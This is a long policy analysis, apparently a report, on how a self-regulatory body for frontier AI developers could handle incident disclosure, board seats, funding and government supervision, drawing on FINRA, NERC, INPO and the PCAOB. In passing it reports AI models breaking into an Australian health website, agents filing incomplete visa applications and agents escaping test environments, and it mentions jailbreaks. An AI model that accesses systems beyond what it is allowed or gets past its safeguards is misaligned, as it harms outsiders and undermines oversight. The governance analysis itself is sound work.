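| Full test results and examiners' notes | Immediately | A summary for each model, when the developer releases it |
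| A fault that the developer can fix | Immediately | Once the developer has fixed it, or after 90 days |
| A fault that would help an attacker even after 90 days | Immediately | Its existence and likely effects, without the method |
| A near miss that affected nobody outside the company | Within days, with no penalty for prompt reporting | In a regular digest of lessons |
| A break-in or other harm to outsiders | Within 24 hours, as must the victim | Within days |

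A useful summary would have to name the developer and state which tests the examiners ran, which ones the model failed, and whether the developer released it anyway. FINRA can leave names out of its annual report because any of its thousands of members might be responsible for a given problem. There are so few frontier developers that a useful summary would usually reveal the company even without its name, and readers would learn little if enough detail were removed to hide it. California will face this problem from 2027, when SB 53 requires the state to publish anonymized, aggregated reports on AI safety incidents.

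The 90-day limit comes from software security, where Google's Project Zero gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. The PCAOB's twelve months would outlast many frontier models, but 90 days is sometimes too short. Developers may never fully block the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and a fix won't reach downloaded copies of an open-weight model, whose users still need to know that the fault exists. An AI body shouldn't copy the PCAOB's rule unchanged, because progress shouldn't be enough to keep a fault secret permanently. The body could eventually publish every serious fault and reward quick repairs by letting the developer announce the fault alongside the fix.

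The case for confidentiality is strongest for near misses. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of aviation mistakes, removed the names and published the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish pilots, waives penalties for most unintentional violations if the pilot reports to NASA within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes. On 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, cited aviation when he proposed a small international trial for sharing reports of AI incidents and near misses, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. He noted that the governments and businesses that use AI models also see serious failures, so developers shouldn't be the only source of reports.

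Secrecy is much harder to defend once a model has harmed someone outside the company. In June 2026 a prototype OpenAI model broke into a section of an Australian health statistics website that held private files. OpenAI didn't tell the government until September, when it sent a message to a general inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Until then, Australia couldn't investigate or protect its files. On 10 November it announced plans for mandatory incident reporting, enforced by a new regulator.

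A government review of the break-in also recommended exploring protections for people and companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that the announcement did not mention "limited use" rules, which would restrict how officials could use a company's report against it. Such a rule makes sense for near misses, but for a break-in it should protect only the report itself, so that investigators could still build a case from other evidence.

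The definition of an incident needs as much care as the deadline. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But most of its definitions require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, so a model copying private files without hurting anyone might not count. A better rule would cover any unauthorized access to someone else's system, whatever the damage, and would require the developer to reach a named official at the affected organization.

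SAFA's founders plan to set rules for reporting incidents, but it is still unclear who would receive the reports. If only member companies did, SAFA would resemble INPO without a regulator like the NRC, which at least got its own copies of the reports on mishaps. Before SAFA opens, its founders could sign an agreement to give CAISI copies, and they could commit in SAFA's charter to telling victims about incidents directly.

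## Board seats, funding and staff independence

A commitment in SAFA's charter has little effect if the companies that made it can vote to remove it or stop paying the people who apply it. Utility executives hold every seat on INPO's board, people from brokerages hold almost half the seats on FINRA's board, and grid companies hold no seats on NERC's.

### Who sits on the boards

The *Composition and Qualifications of the Board* section of FINRA's by-laws requires 16 to 25 governors, with more public governors than industry ones. In July 2026 FINRA listed 12 public governors, 10 industry governors and its chief executive, which matches the split that Thomas gives. Small member firms elect three of the industry governors, mid-size firms one and large firms three. The board fills the other three industry seats and all the public seats from its nominating committee's candidates. Governors serve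 three-year terms, and no more than two in a row.

A public governor may not have a material business relationship with a brokerage or an SRO, but may have worked in the industry before. The public governors in 2026 included a former finance chief of the brokerage Piper Sandler, a retired technology chief of Morgan Stanley, and two former directors of the SEC division that oversees trading. They know the business well enough to question what FINRA's staff tell them, though they may also share the brokerages' view of what counts as reasonable. The three specialists who wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations mention concerns about "composition drift", in which the public members' conflicts of interest shift over time and pull a board away from the public's priorities.

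The public majority is also thin. A majority on the 23-member board is 12 votes, so the industry governors and the chief executive need only one public governor to win. In September 2024, when FINRA had 13 public seats, they would have needed two. The chair in 2026 came from the brokerage Raymond James, and another industry governor was the chief legal officer of Robinhood, which had agreed to a $26 million FINRA fine the year before. His seat shows how close FINRA's leadership is to the firms it penalizes, but it is not evidence about the fine itself, because FINRA's staff negotiate such settlements without the board.

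NERC's trustees, apart from its president, must be independent of the companies NERC polices. Under NERC's *Board of Trustees Nominating Committee Mandate* (2022), independent trustees who aren't up for re-election choose the candidates with at least three people from the Member Representatives Committee, where utilities, large customers and other groups have seats. The Member Representatives Committee then elects the trustees. NERC's *Governance Guidelines* (2022) require trustees to put NERC's mission above their own financial interests, and NERC gives new trustees ten days to resolve any conflict of interest.

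Utilities have no vote on a particular NERC fine, but a trustee who wants another term needs support from their representatives. Utilities can't easily change this structure, because FERC must approve amendments to NERC's bylaws. In 2009, NERC waited ten weeks for FERC's permission to add a twelfth trustee.

INPO has nothing like this separation. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), its 27 member companies elected the board every year, and the 14 directors were 12 chief executives and two presidents of member utilities. An advisory council of 9 to 15 people, mostly from outside the nuclear industry, could offer opinions but had no vote. The board also chooses INPO's president, who rates the directors' own plants. Zack Pate worked for a board of utility executives when he wrote his letter about Peach Bottom, so an inspector can be tough under industry control,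 but he needs the other executives to back him.

### Where the staff come from

INPO borrows many of its inspectors from utilities. In 2007, utility employees on loan for 18 to 24 months made up about a third of its technical staff, and utilities had sent more than 600 other people for short visits the year before. Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, puts INPO's staff at 300, with about 60 more on loan, the same numbers as in 2007.

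Engineers on loan from utilities to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) know how a plant runs today, and they bring what they learn back to their own companies. But their next promotion depends on a utility, which gives them a conflict of interest. INPO can reduce it by sending engineers to inspect other companies' plants. That would help less among five frontier AI developers, because any of the other four could be an engineer's next employer.

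FINRA has permanent staff and restricts some of what they can do after they leave. For a year, a former officer may not represent anyone in FINRA's disciplinary proceedings, and a former employee may not give expert testimony there for anyone except FINRA. Neither rule stops an examiner from joining a brokerage.

Thomas would likewise have a permanent staff who report to the board, and would confine people on loan to the committees that draft rules. The Council on Foreign Relations proposal recommends scholarships, stable careers and conflict rules, so that evaluation becomes a profession and stops being "a waystation to frontier company employment". These measures are sensible, but neither proposal covers shares that staff own in developers. Suppose an examiner once worked for a developer and still owns $5 million of its stock. A delay that cut the company's value by 10 percent would cost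 her $500,000, half a year's pay at Thomas's benchmark salary of $1 million. She should have to sell the shares or stay off that company's cases. NERC's ten days may be too short for a sale, because shares in a private company can be hard to sell.

### What the payers can threaten

Each body's income gives somebody a means of pressure, though often not the company under inspection.

| Body | Who pays | What a payer can do about an unwelcome decision |
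|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Brokerages, mainly according to revenue, staff and trading | Lobby the SEC or Congress, or move business to an advisory arm that FINRA doesn't oversee |
| NERC | Electricity suppliers, largely according to consumption | Argue before FERC for a smaller budget |
| INPO | Nuclear operators, according to their number of sites and reactors | Leave, and risk losing insurance |
| PCAOB | Mostly public companies, according to market value | Lobby the SEC, which approves the budget |

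NERC sends FERC its entire budget and business plan more than four months before each financial year. Once FERC approves them, FERC's rules require companies to pay their share. A utility therefore can't withhold its money in response to a fine, and a brokerage can't withhold its money either if it wants to stay in business.

INPO's budget was $81.6 million in 2007, or about $3 million per member. Exelon, then the largest operator, ran 17 of the 104 US reactors, so it probably paid around a sixth of the dues. If it had left, INPO would have had to cut programmes or charge the other members more. But Exelon would have risked losing the insurance on its 17 reactors, a far greater loss. INPO says it has never needed to suspend a member.

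Fines are a poor source of income for an inspector. FINRA bars their use in deciding staff pay, and NERC's regional entities generally use them to reduce the next year's charges. Congress set a stricter rule for the PCAOB, which must spend its penalties on scholarships for accounting students. An AI body would need a rule that strict. The EU's maximum fine for a developer with $40 billion in revenue is $1.2 billion, which would equal six years' income for a body with a budget of $200 million. If the body could keep that money, its staff would have a strong incentive to seek fines rather than settle for corrections.

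Executive pay can also make a leader cautious. According to Siviq's *RF Willard*, a profile drawn from tax filings, INPO's chief executive received $7,564,547 in 2024. That is two and a half times his average over 11 filings, so it may include deferred pay. Pay in the millions lets INPO hire someone utility executives will treat as an equal, but a chief executive with that much to lose may hesitate to anger the directors who chose him. An AI body that pays its engineers $1 million will probably have to pay its leader more. Its independent directors should set that pay in a multi-year contract.

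### The experiment in Gujarat

A company has the most influence over an inspector it chooses and pays. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year field experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to test what happens when companies neither choose nor pay their inspectors.

Since 1996 Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire a certified auditor, who measured their emissions in three seasons of the year and reported to the regulator. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost the auditor roughly 40,000. Many auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements.

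The sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 under the old system and put the other 233, selected at random, under a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20 percent of the readings, typically about ten days later.
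- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the repeat ones. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half 52,500.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke and that 73 percent were just below it. When the colleges measured the same plants, 59 percent were over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

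The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent and the understatement of pollution levels by roughly 70 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new one, so better auditors can't explain the change. Some false reporting remained. Auditors under the new system still put 39 percent of smoke readings just below the limit, where the colleges found only 14 percent.

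About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than those under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. For a common measure of organic waste in water, that is equivalent to about 43 milligrams per litre, and the legal limit is 30. Most of the improvement was in water, and the drop in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the estimated difference came from a few very dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

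The heaviest polluters made nearly all the cuts, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely moved. The way Gujarat's regulator used penalties explains this pattern. It threatened closure or ordered the power cut off in over 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases just above the limit. Plants changed their behaviour when honest reports exposed them to a serious penalty. A body that adopted Gujarat's payment system without any sanctions could expect better information but much less improvement in conduct.

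The experiment has other limits as a guide to SROs. The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the central pool's separate effect is unknown. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but the researchers had no comparison group for that step. They also raised the money for the pool themselves, whereas SRO members could fight over the size of an industry levy. Two years may be too short for plants to find new ways of influencing auditors. About 30 percent of plants under both systems did not file the legally required audit in the first year.

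Paying auditors for accuracy would be harder with AI tests, because a model's tendency to deceive has no universally accepted true value to check against, as a water sample does. Accuracy pay would work better for tests that a second team can repeat, such as whether a model can break into a given system. Random assignment would also be difficult, because there are few qualified auditors and each would have a lot to learn about a developer. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client is expensive. An AI body could assign an auditor for three years, pay a fixed fee and have another team repeat one test in five.

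The 2026 plans mostly resemble Gujarat's old system. Under both the Accord and Google's FARO plan, each developer would hire its own auditor. SAFA's founders want to certify auditors, but Gujarat's regulator certified its auditors every two years and they still made up readings.

### Five boards and one delayed model

Suppose an AI body has five member developers and an annual budget of $200 million, of which the largest member pays 40 percent. Examiners find that this member's new model gives hackers too much help, and they want to delay its release for a month. The member appeals to the board.

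On an INPO-style board, the five chief executives would decide. The four rivals might uphold the delay to win customers, or lift it because their own models come next, and neither motive relates to the risk from hackers. If membership were voluntary, the largest member could also leave and withdraw its $80 million a year, enough to employ 80 examiners.

Hassabis's plan wouldn't necessarily do better, because it doesn't say how many board members would be independent. Thomas also questions the kind of expert Hassabis has in mind, and thinks governors should be more like activist investors than Turing Award winners, with judgement and the ability to stand up to companies. Some governors would still have to understand the test results, or the board would depend on the examiners and the developer to interpret them.

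Thomas's own design is the most complete. He would have developers jointly elect the industry governors and give independent governors a majority of two or three seats. With seven independents and five industry governors, a united industry would need only one independent's vote to force a tie and defeat a proposed delay for one developer. If that developer's four rivals supported the delay, they would need only three independents to impose it. Leaving such cases to the independents would remove both problems. Joint elections wouldn't help much at first, since each of the five developers could expect to win one of the five industry seats. Thomas accepts that founding developers may each need a seat until membership grows.

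Thomas would choose independents through a nominating committee with an independent majority, and each candidate would need separate majorities of the industry governors and the sitting independents. The supervising agency could veto the choice. This process should produce independents whom the developers respect, but any three industry governors could block a candidate known for being strict. They could also leave seats empty until the independents lost their majority. To prevent this, the statute should let the independents fill a seat alone once it has been empty for, say, 90 days. Thomas would also give governors staggered terms of more than four years. A single term with no reappointment would be safer, because a governor who voted for a delay would never need the developers' approval again.

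To reduce any one developer's leverage, Thomas would charge companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. If those companies sold $200 billion of computing a year, a 0.1 percent levy would cover the $200 million budget. The law would have to count computing that a company uses itself, or Meta would contribute little from its own data centres. Google would still be both a developer and one of the largest payers. It couldn't refuse to pay, but it could lobby the agency that approves the budget, whose head the president can now dismiss. Thomas's legal minimum for the levy matters most here, because it would stop the agency from slashing the body's funding after an unpopular decision.

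The Council on Foreign Relations authors would separate writing the standards from testing. Only money from outside the industry would pay for the standards, while developers would fund shared testing tools. Institutions with a record of public service, such as the research organization RAND, would run the tests. Developers would sign multiyear agreements that tied their funding to access, including access to models they use only internally. The largest funder in the example therefore couldn't quietly cut off the examiners, but it could still break the agreement and argue about it in court for longer than the model's useful life. The authors also want seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, who would have less to gain from the outcome than rival developers. They don't say where the neutral money would come from, or who could order the delay.

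SAFA's founders have not announced a board structure or a source of funds. They have discussed candidates, and 李 names several besides Krishnan, Rice and Prabhakar. One is David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and venture capitalist. The candidates for science adviser include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Under FINRA's test for a public governor, Christiano would probably have to leave the foundation, which controls OpenAI, and Friedberg's eligibility would depend on his investments. The test would be reasonable for SAFA's leaders too, since a science adviser may have to interpret results that delay a founder's model.

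A well-chosen leader couldn't stop the largest founder from leaving after such a decision, but advance payment would make the threat of leaving much weaker. Five years of work at $200 million a year would cost $1 billion, or about $333 million for each of the three founders. If they put that money into an independent trust before the first test, with no right to a refund, the trust could keep paying the examiners after a founder left.

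## Government supervision and the threat of direct regulation

Advance payment could keep SAFA's examiners working after a founder left, but it couldn't make them strict. Federal agencies can step in when FINRA or NERC is too lenient. INPO has no such supervisor, although the NRC has full power over the plants INPO inspects.

### What each agency can do

| | SEC and FINRA | FERC and NERC | NRC and INPO |
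|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Approves them, and can add to or delete from them | Approves them or sends them back, and can order one on a named subject | No say over INPO's objectives; writes its own rules for plants |
| Penalties on firms | Hears appeals, and can cancel or reduce a penalty | Can affirm, change or cancel a penalty | INPO imposes none |
| Direct action against firms | Yes | Yes | Yes |
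| Action against the private body | Censure, limits on its activities, removal of directors, loss of registration | Orders to comply, loss of certification | None |

FINRA has to file every rule change with the SEC, which publishes it for comment. The SEC then has 45 days to decide, but it can extend the process to as much as 240 days. If it misses the final deadline, the rule takes effect anyway. Minor changes take effect at once, and the SEC has 60 days to suspend them. As Thomas argues, this is much faster than legislation, but it can still be slow. In 2022 FINRA proposed a trial that would let brokerages inspect their branch offices remotely. It withdrew the proposal, filed a new version in April 2023, won approval that November and started the trial in July 2024. An AI body would need most changes to its tests to take effect at once, as FINRA's minor changes do.

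The SEC seldom changes a self-regulator's rules directly. In 1988 it added a rule that barred stock exchanges from listing companies that reduced existing shareholders' voting rights. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 1990 because Congress hadn't given the SEC power over that subject. The exchanges adopted a similar policy in 1994, after the SEC's chairman urged them to.

The SEC used its power to punish NASD, FINRA's predecessor, after a pricing scandal. Share prices then moved in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 two economists found that dealers in many leading Nasdaq stocks almost never quoted odd eighths, which kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. The gap cost a customer who bought and then sold 1,000 shares at least $250, twice the cost of a one-eighth gap. In 1996 the SEC censured NASD for failing to police the dealers, and NASD agreed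 to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years. The SEC also required more public members on NASD's board.

FERC can order NERC to write a standard quickly, though it can't write one itself. In April 2013 gunmen disabled 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, California. In March 2014 FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose a standard for protecting critical substations, and NERC met the deadline. FERC approved the standard that November, but ordered NERC to remove the word "widespread" from the description of the damage that made a substation critical, because the word might have exempted some important sites.

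FERC has more power than Thomas suggests when he says it cannot impose consequences if NERC's response to such an order is inadequate. In 2010, after the industry had voted down a change FERC had ordered to the facility ratings standard, FERC made NERC revise its procedures so that its trustees could proceed despite such a vote. Thomas is right that FERC cannot put its own text in force, but the supervisor he proposes could. It could ask the AI body for a rule by a legal deadline and impose its own if the response fell short. Without that pressure, he argues, the body's best strategy would be to write one set of rules that satisfied the statute and then stop.

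The NRC can fine a nuclear operator or suspend its licence, and it ordered Peach Bottom to shut down in 1987. It cannot change INPO's ratings, choose its directors or make it inspect a particular plant; it can only decide how much weight to give INPO's work.

### Why a self-regulator enforces too little

*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight*, by the economists DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2005), models how an SRO polices fraud. In the model, a customer gives money to an agent, such as a broker, who can see how the investment performed when the customer can't. The agent could falsely report a poor result and keep the difference. The SRO decides how often to investigate agents and how heavily to punish those it catches. The agents then compete for customers through the terms they offer.

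The SRO in the model aims to make its members, the agents, as well off as possible. If it investigates often, agents will stay honest even for a low fee, and competition pushes fees down. If it investigates rarely, customers have to pay agents enough to make honesty worthwhile, and a rival can't win them over by charging less because they would expect him to steal. Weak enforcement thus protects profits that competition would otherwise remove. The SRO still does some policing, since customers would avoid a market with none, but less than customers would choose.

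DeMarzo and his co-authors then add a government that cares about customers and can run its own investigations, at a higher cost than the SRO's. The government investigates only if the benefit to customers exceeds that cost. The SRO's members would rather avoid this, so the SRO raises its own enforcement just enough that government investigations aren't worth the expense. The government investigates nobody, but its threat makes the SRO stricter. *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* reports an experiment whose results matched these predictions, under conditions chosen to fit the theory.

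### An illustrative example

The figures in this simplified example are invented. Suppose a developer would gain $30 million by skipping a required safety test and releasing its model early. The SRO can fine it $100 million, and a supervising agency can fine it $400 million. The agency will check one release in ten if it thinks the SRO is too lax. An SRO examination costs a developer $2 million in staff time and delay, while an agency examination costs $20 million because the agency's staff know less about the company and need longer.

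| | No agency, lax SRO | Lax SRO, so agency steps in | Strict SRO, so agency stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases the SRO checks | 10% | 10% | 35% |
| Releases the agency checks | None | 10% | None |
| Expected fine for skipping the test | $10 million | $50 million | $35 million |
| Expected result of skipping the test | Gain of $20 million | Loss of $20 million | Loss of $5 million |
| Average cost of examinations per release | $0.2 million | $2.2 million | $0.7 million |

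With no government agency, the members want the SRO to check only 10 percent of releases, because each of them can then profit by skipping tests. Once the agency exists, it intervenes if the SRO checks that few, and developers have to run the tests and also pay for the agency's examinations. They do better if the SRO checks 35 percent of releases, because they still have to run the tests but pay $1.5 million less per release for examinations.

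The threat works only if the members believe it. If they think there is a one in four chance that the agency will step in, the expected fine under a lax SRO is $10 million plus a quarter of $40 million, or $20 million. That is less than the $30 million gain, so skipping the test still pays. The expected fine equals the gain only if they put the chance at one half.

### Is the threat credible for AI developers?

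The SRO model fits AI imperfectly, and the differences mostly strengthen the case for a threat of direct regulation. A broker's victims are his customers, who can take their money elsewhere, but a hospital that a developer's AI agents break into may never have bought anything from the developer. An AI SRO would therefore face even less market pressure than an SRO of brokers does. Developers may want their rivals policed once a strict rule exists, but they all save money if the common rule is weak.

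A government also needs the means to investigate, and CAISI has very little. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the office receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget and enough to pay ten engineers at Thomas's benchmark salary. In November the office, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. If DeMarzo and his co-authors are right, Congress could make an industry body stricter by giving CAISI more money and legal power to test, even if CAISI never opened a case.

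The government showed in June that it could take a model offline, which is a heavier penalty than any fine in the example. But in the example, the agency stays away if the SRO does its job. Nobody has told AI developers what would keep the government away. The Cato Institute complains that the Accord leaves companies unsure when, how and on what grounds officials may intervene. If the government could issue an order no matter how strict SAFA was, members would gain little protection by paying for a strict SAFA.

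### Which agency could supervise

Thomas wants the supervisor to approve the SRO's rules, hear appeals, and examine the SRO itself. No existing agency is ready to do all three.

The SEC has the most relevant experience. It has overseen self-regulators since 1934, and its staff can tell whom a proposed rule favours. It lacks people who could judge whether a model helps someone make a pathogen, as well as the security clearances for the most sensitive tests. Its appeals can also be slow, and John Saad's case took 14 years. Congress could set deadlines for AI cases.

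The Commerce Department's CAISI already tests frontier models. Thomas would move CAISI's testing and its coordination with other agencies to a new office within Commerce, because its parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, writes standards but doesn't regulate. The institute would keep CAISI's work on general standards and foreign models. Commerce traditionally promotes American industry, which may make it a lenient supervisor. It also imposed the June export controls, so it would be judging an SRO's tests while holding a separate power to override them. Congress would have to specify how the two powers work together.

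A new agency would have neither the SEC's other duties nor Commerce's habit of promoting business. In April Thomas preferred this option and compared it to the creation of the SEC. By July he said it would be the hardest option to get through Congress and could take years to set up, and he wanted to build on CAISI instead. His change of mind seems right, given how fast the models are changing. Since CAISI has never supervised self-regulators, an office built on it could hire some of the SEC and FERC staff who do.

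A new agency would once have had another advantage, because Congress could protect its leaders from dismissal. The president can now remove them at will, so Thomas relies on the SRO's own board for independence. Concern about political influence has already arisen at CAISI. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften CAISI's findings to please the industry, while others think closer ties could bring CAISI more money and influence.

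### What SAFA would lose without a supervisor

SAFA's three founders originally wanted federal oversight, according to Stan. Without it, SAFA loses the main reason an SRO has to be strict, as well as several practical benefits.

A supervisor can break a deadlock. Suppose SAFA's founders can't agree on a test for cyberattack skills because each wants one that its own model will pass. FERC could order NERC to produce a standard in 90 days, but nobody could order SAFA to. A developer that thought SAFA had treated it unfairly would have no agency to appeal to, and would probably sue under antitrust law. SAFA couldn't defend itself by citing government supervision, as the New York Stock Exchange did in 1975.

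Independence from the government has one advantage. A private body could publish a finding that the White House wanted to keep quiet, or resist pressure to fail a model whose developer had annoyed the president. To keep that freedom and recover some of the benefits of government supervision, the founders could send each draft standard to CAISI, publish its objections with a reply, and let an outside arbitrator decide appeals. These steps would not replace the pressure of an agency that could take over the work.

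INPO has lasted without a supervisor partly because the NRC regulates its members closely. SAFA would have no such regulator beside it.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The administration's plans for supervision now depend largely on the Super Intelligence Force. Its chairman, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the SEC, so he knows how an agency supervises a self-regulator. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reported that Clayton may permit industry leaders to set up an SRO for safety and security standards. Companies don't need permission to form a private body, so Clayton could help SAFA more by arranging for an agency to review its work.

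The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October and has 120 days to report. The deadline is 12 February 2027 if the 120 days run from that meeting, as Stan (2026) counts them in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, or 1 February if they run from the president's announcement on 4 October. The Force has also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability".

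The Force has taken its clearest position on incidents. After Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department website during testing between May and August, the Force's leaders warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief and one of three vice chairs, will build a system for laboratories to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards).

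On 17 October, Clayton said that the public wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk (2026), which also reported that the Force was considering mandatory reporting. He rejected the idea that a developer could blame an autonomous system, saying, "If your product does that, you are responsible." According to the Hindustan Times, the charter includes questions about whether the law should require laboratories to report breaches and attempts to get around their safeguards, and about the effects of excessive regulation.

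Other evidence suggests that a binding rule is some way off. The Force's first meeting didn't discuss new laws or rules. In September Clayton said that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws could deal with harm from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Those laws mostly apply after someone has been harmed, and they don't generally require a company to tell the government about a break-in within a day. A 2022 federal law provides for reports of cyber incidents within 72 hours, but from the critical infrastructure companies that are attacked, so a developer whose product carried out the attack would have no duty under that law.

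The Force had not published any recommendations by early December. That month, it met with the Accord's signatories and discussed dates for the companies' own controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, told CNN that the Force lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress. She has a point, because a later president could abolish the Force at once.

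The threat of enforcement could also grow through the Federal Trade Commission and Congress. In September the FTC disclosed an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, and it plans to compel testimony from executives, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the new Democratic majorities in Congress will investigate AI companies too. The president could veto any bill they passed, so Congress is more likely to force disclosures than to create a supervisor before 2029.

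The Justice Department's task force, announced in November, could strengthen or weaken the threat. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force can ask prosecutors to notify it before they open an AI case or bring charges. That could make enforcement more consistent, but gives a few officials an early chance to discourage a case. The task force will also advise on legislation that promotes AI "without burdensome regulation".

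### Does an industry body prevent a law or prepare one?

Critics fear that SAFA would give politicians an excuse to do nothing. In the model by DeMarzo and his co-authors, the SRO aims to prevent government intervention. This is harmless, and even cheaper for everyone, as long as the government remains ready to act. It becomes a problem when officials treat the SRO's existence as proof that they no longer need to be ready.

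Self-regulation in the nuclear industry contributed to a years-long delay in binding rules on staff training. A law enacted in January 1983 directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to issue regulations or other guidance on training. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, was already building its accreditation system, and in 1985 the NRC issued a policy statement that relied on that system and imposed no binding requirements. The campaign group Public Citizen sued. In 1990 a federal appeals court ruled that the statement didn't satisfy the law, and the NRC issued a binding rule in 1993. INPO didn't cause the delay alone, since the NRC chose to rely on its system.

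Self-regulation can also make later government regulation easier to introduce. When the NRC wrote its rule, it accepted INPO's accreditation as a way to comply, so plants didn't have to start again. FERC likewise got enforceable grid standards quickly because the industry had already written most of them. An agency that had to invent its own tests for frontier models would probably take much longer. SAFA's work could save it years, provided SAFA published its tests in enough detail for an agency to adopt them.

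A private body can also weaken the pressure that customers put on its members. *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007) found that an SRO's investigations can replace the reputational penalties that the agents it oversees would otherwise suffer, which benefits those agents and harms their customers. A bank might normally drop a developer whose AI agents had escaped from a test environment, but it might stay if SAFA investigated and found that the developer had broken none of its rules.

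AI Central makes a different complaint about the Accord, which says its measures "may make sense to codify into laws and regulations". If Congress codified them, the signatories would in effect have written their own law and shown that they complied before it took effect. This risk is real, but it concerns the law's content. A supervisor with the SEC's power to add to an SRO's rules could correct a weak standard, whereas one that could only approve or reject the industry's text might have to choose between a weak standard and none.

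NERC's trustees wanted mandatory rules, while the accounting profession's leaders resisted them, so the requests SAFA's founders make to Congress will be a useful sign of their intentions. All three founders have publicly supported some federal role. They could make that support harder to abandon by setting a deadline in SAFA's charter, perhaps two years after launch, for SAFA to submit its rules to a federal supervisor or shut down.

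Congress can act on incidents before SAFA settles its tests. Developers and officials can already recognise a break-in at a government website, though they may argue for years about how to measure a model's ability to deceive. A short law could require prompt reporting and give CAISI the money and authority to investigate.

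## Constitutional challenges to private enforcers in the United States

A law that gave an industry body power over AI developers would probably face a lawsuit within months. In December 2020 Congress put a private regulator in charge of doping and safety in thoroughbred racing. Opponents sued in 2021, and the courts still disagree about the law. Challengers in that dispute and in the suits against FINRA raise four constitutional objections:

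- **Private nondelegation.** Congress may not hand government power to a private body that no public agency adequately supervises.
- **Appointments.** Anyone who holds a continuing post with significant federal authority is an "officer of the United States". The president must appoint such officers with the Senate's consent, although Congress may let the president alone, a court or the head of a department appoint lesser ones.
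- **Removal.** The president must be able to dismiss the people who exercise executive power for him.
- **Jury and due process.** A person facing a penalty may have a right to a jury, and always has a right to an impartial decision-maker.

Whether a regulator is private or governmental affects which constitutional objection threatens it most. Courts ask whether a government agency really controls a private regulator, and whether a government regulator's leaders properly hold their posts. FINRA's challengers argue that it fails both tests.

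### From coal to horse racing

In 1935 Congress made limits on working hours binding on every coal producer if the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal and a majority of miners agreed to them. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) the Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because it gave power to private people whose interests might conflict with those of the competitors they governed.

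Congress then passed a new law that let boards of coal producers propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld the law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards worked under the commission, which set the prices.

The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020 tested the line between the two rulings. It empowered a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce national rules under the FTC's supervision. Congress copied the securities system but left out the SEC's power to rewrite FINRA's rules, so the FTC could only check that a proposal was consistent with the Act. When the Authority issued rules on horseshoes, the FTC told objectors that it had no power to question the Authority's judgement.

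In November 2022, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck down the law giving the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private body, power to regulate racing. Within weeks Congress gave the Federal Trade Commission power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules. That change satisfied both the Fifth Circuit and the Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky and Ohio, and the dispute shifted to the Authority's enforcement powers.

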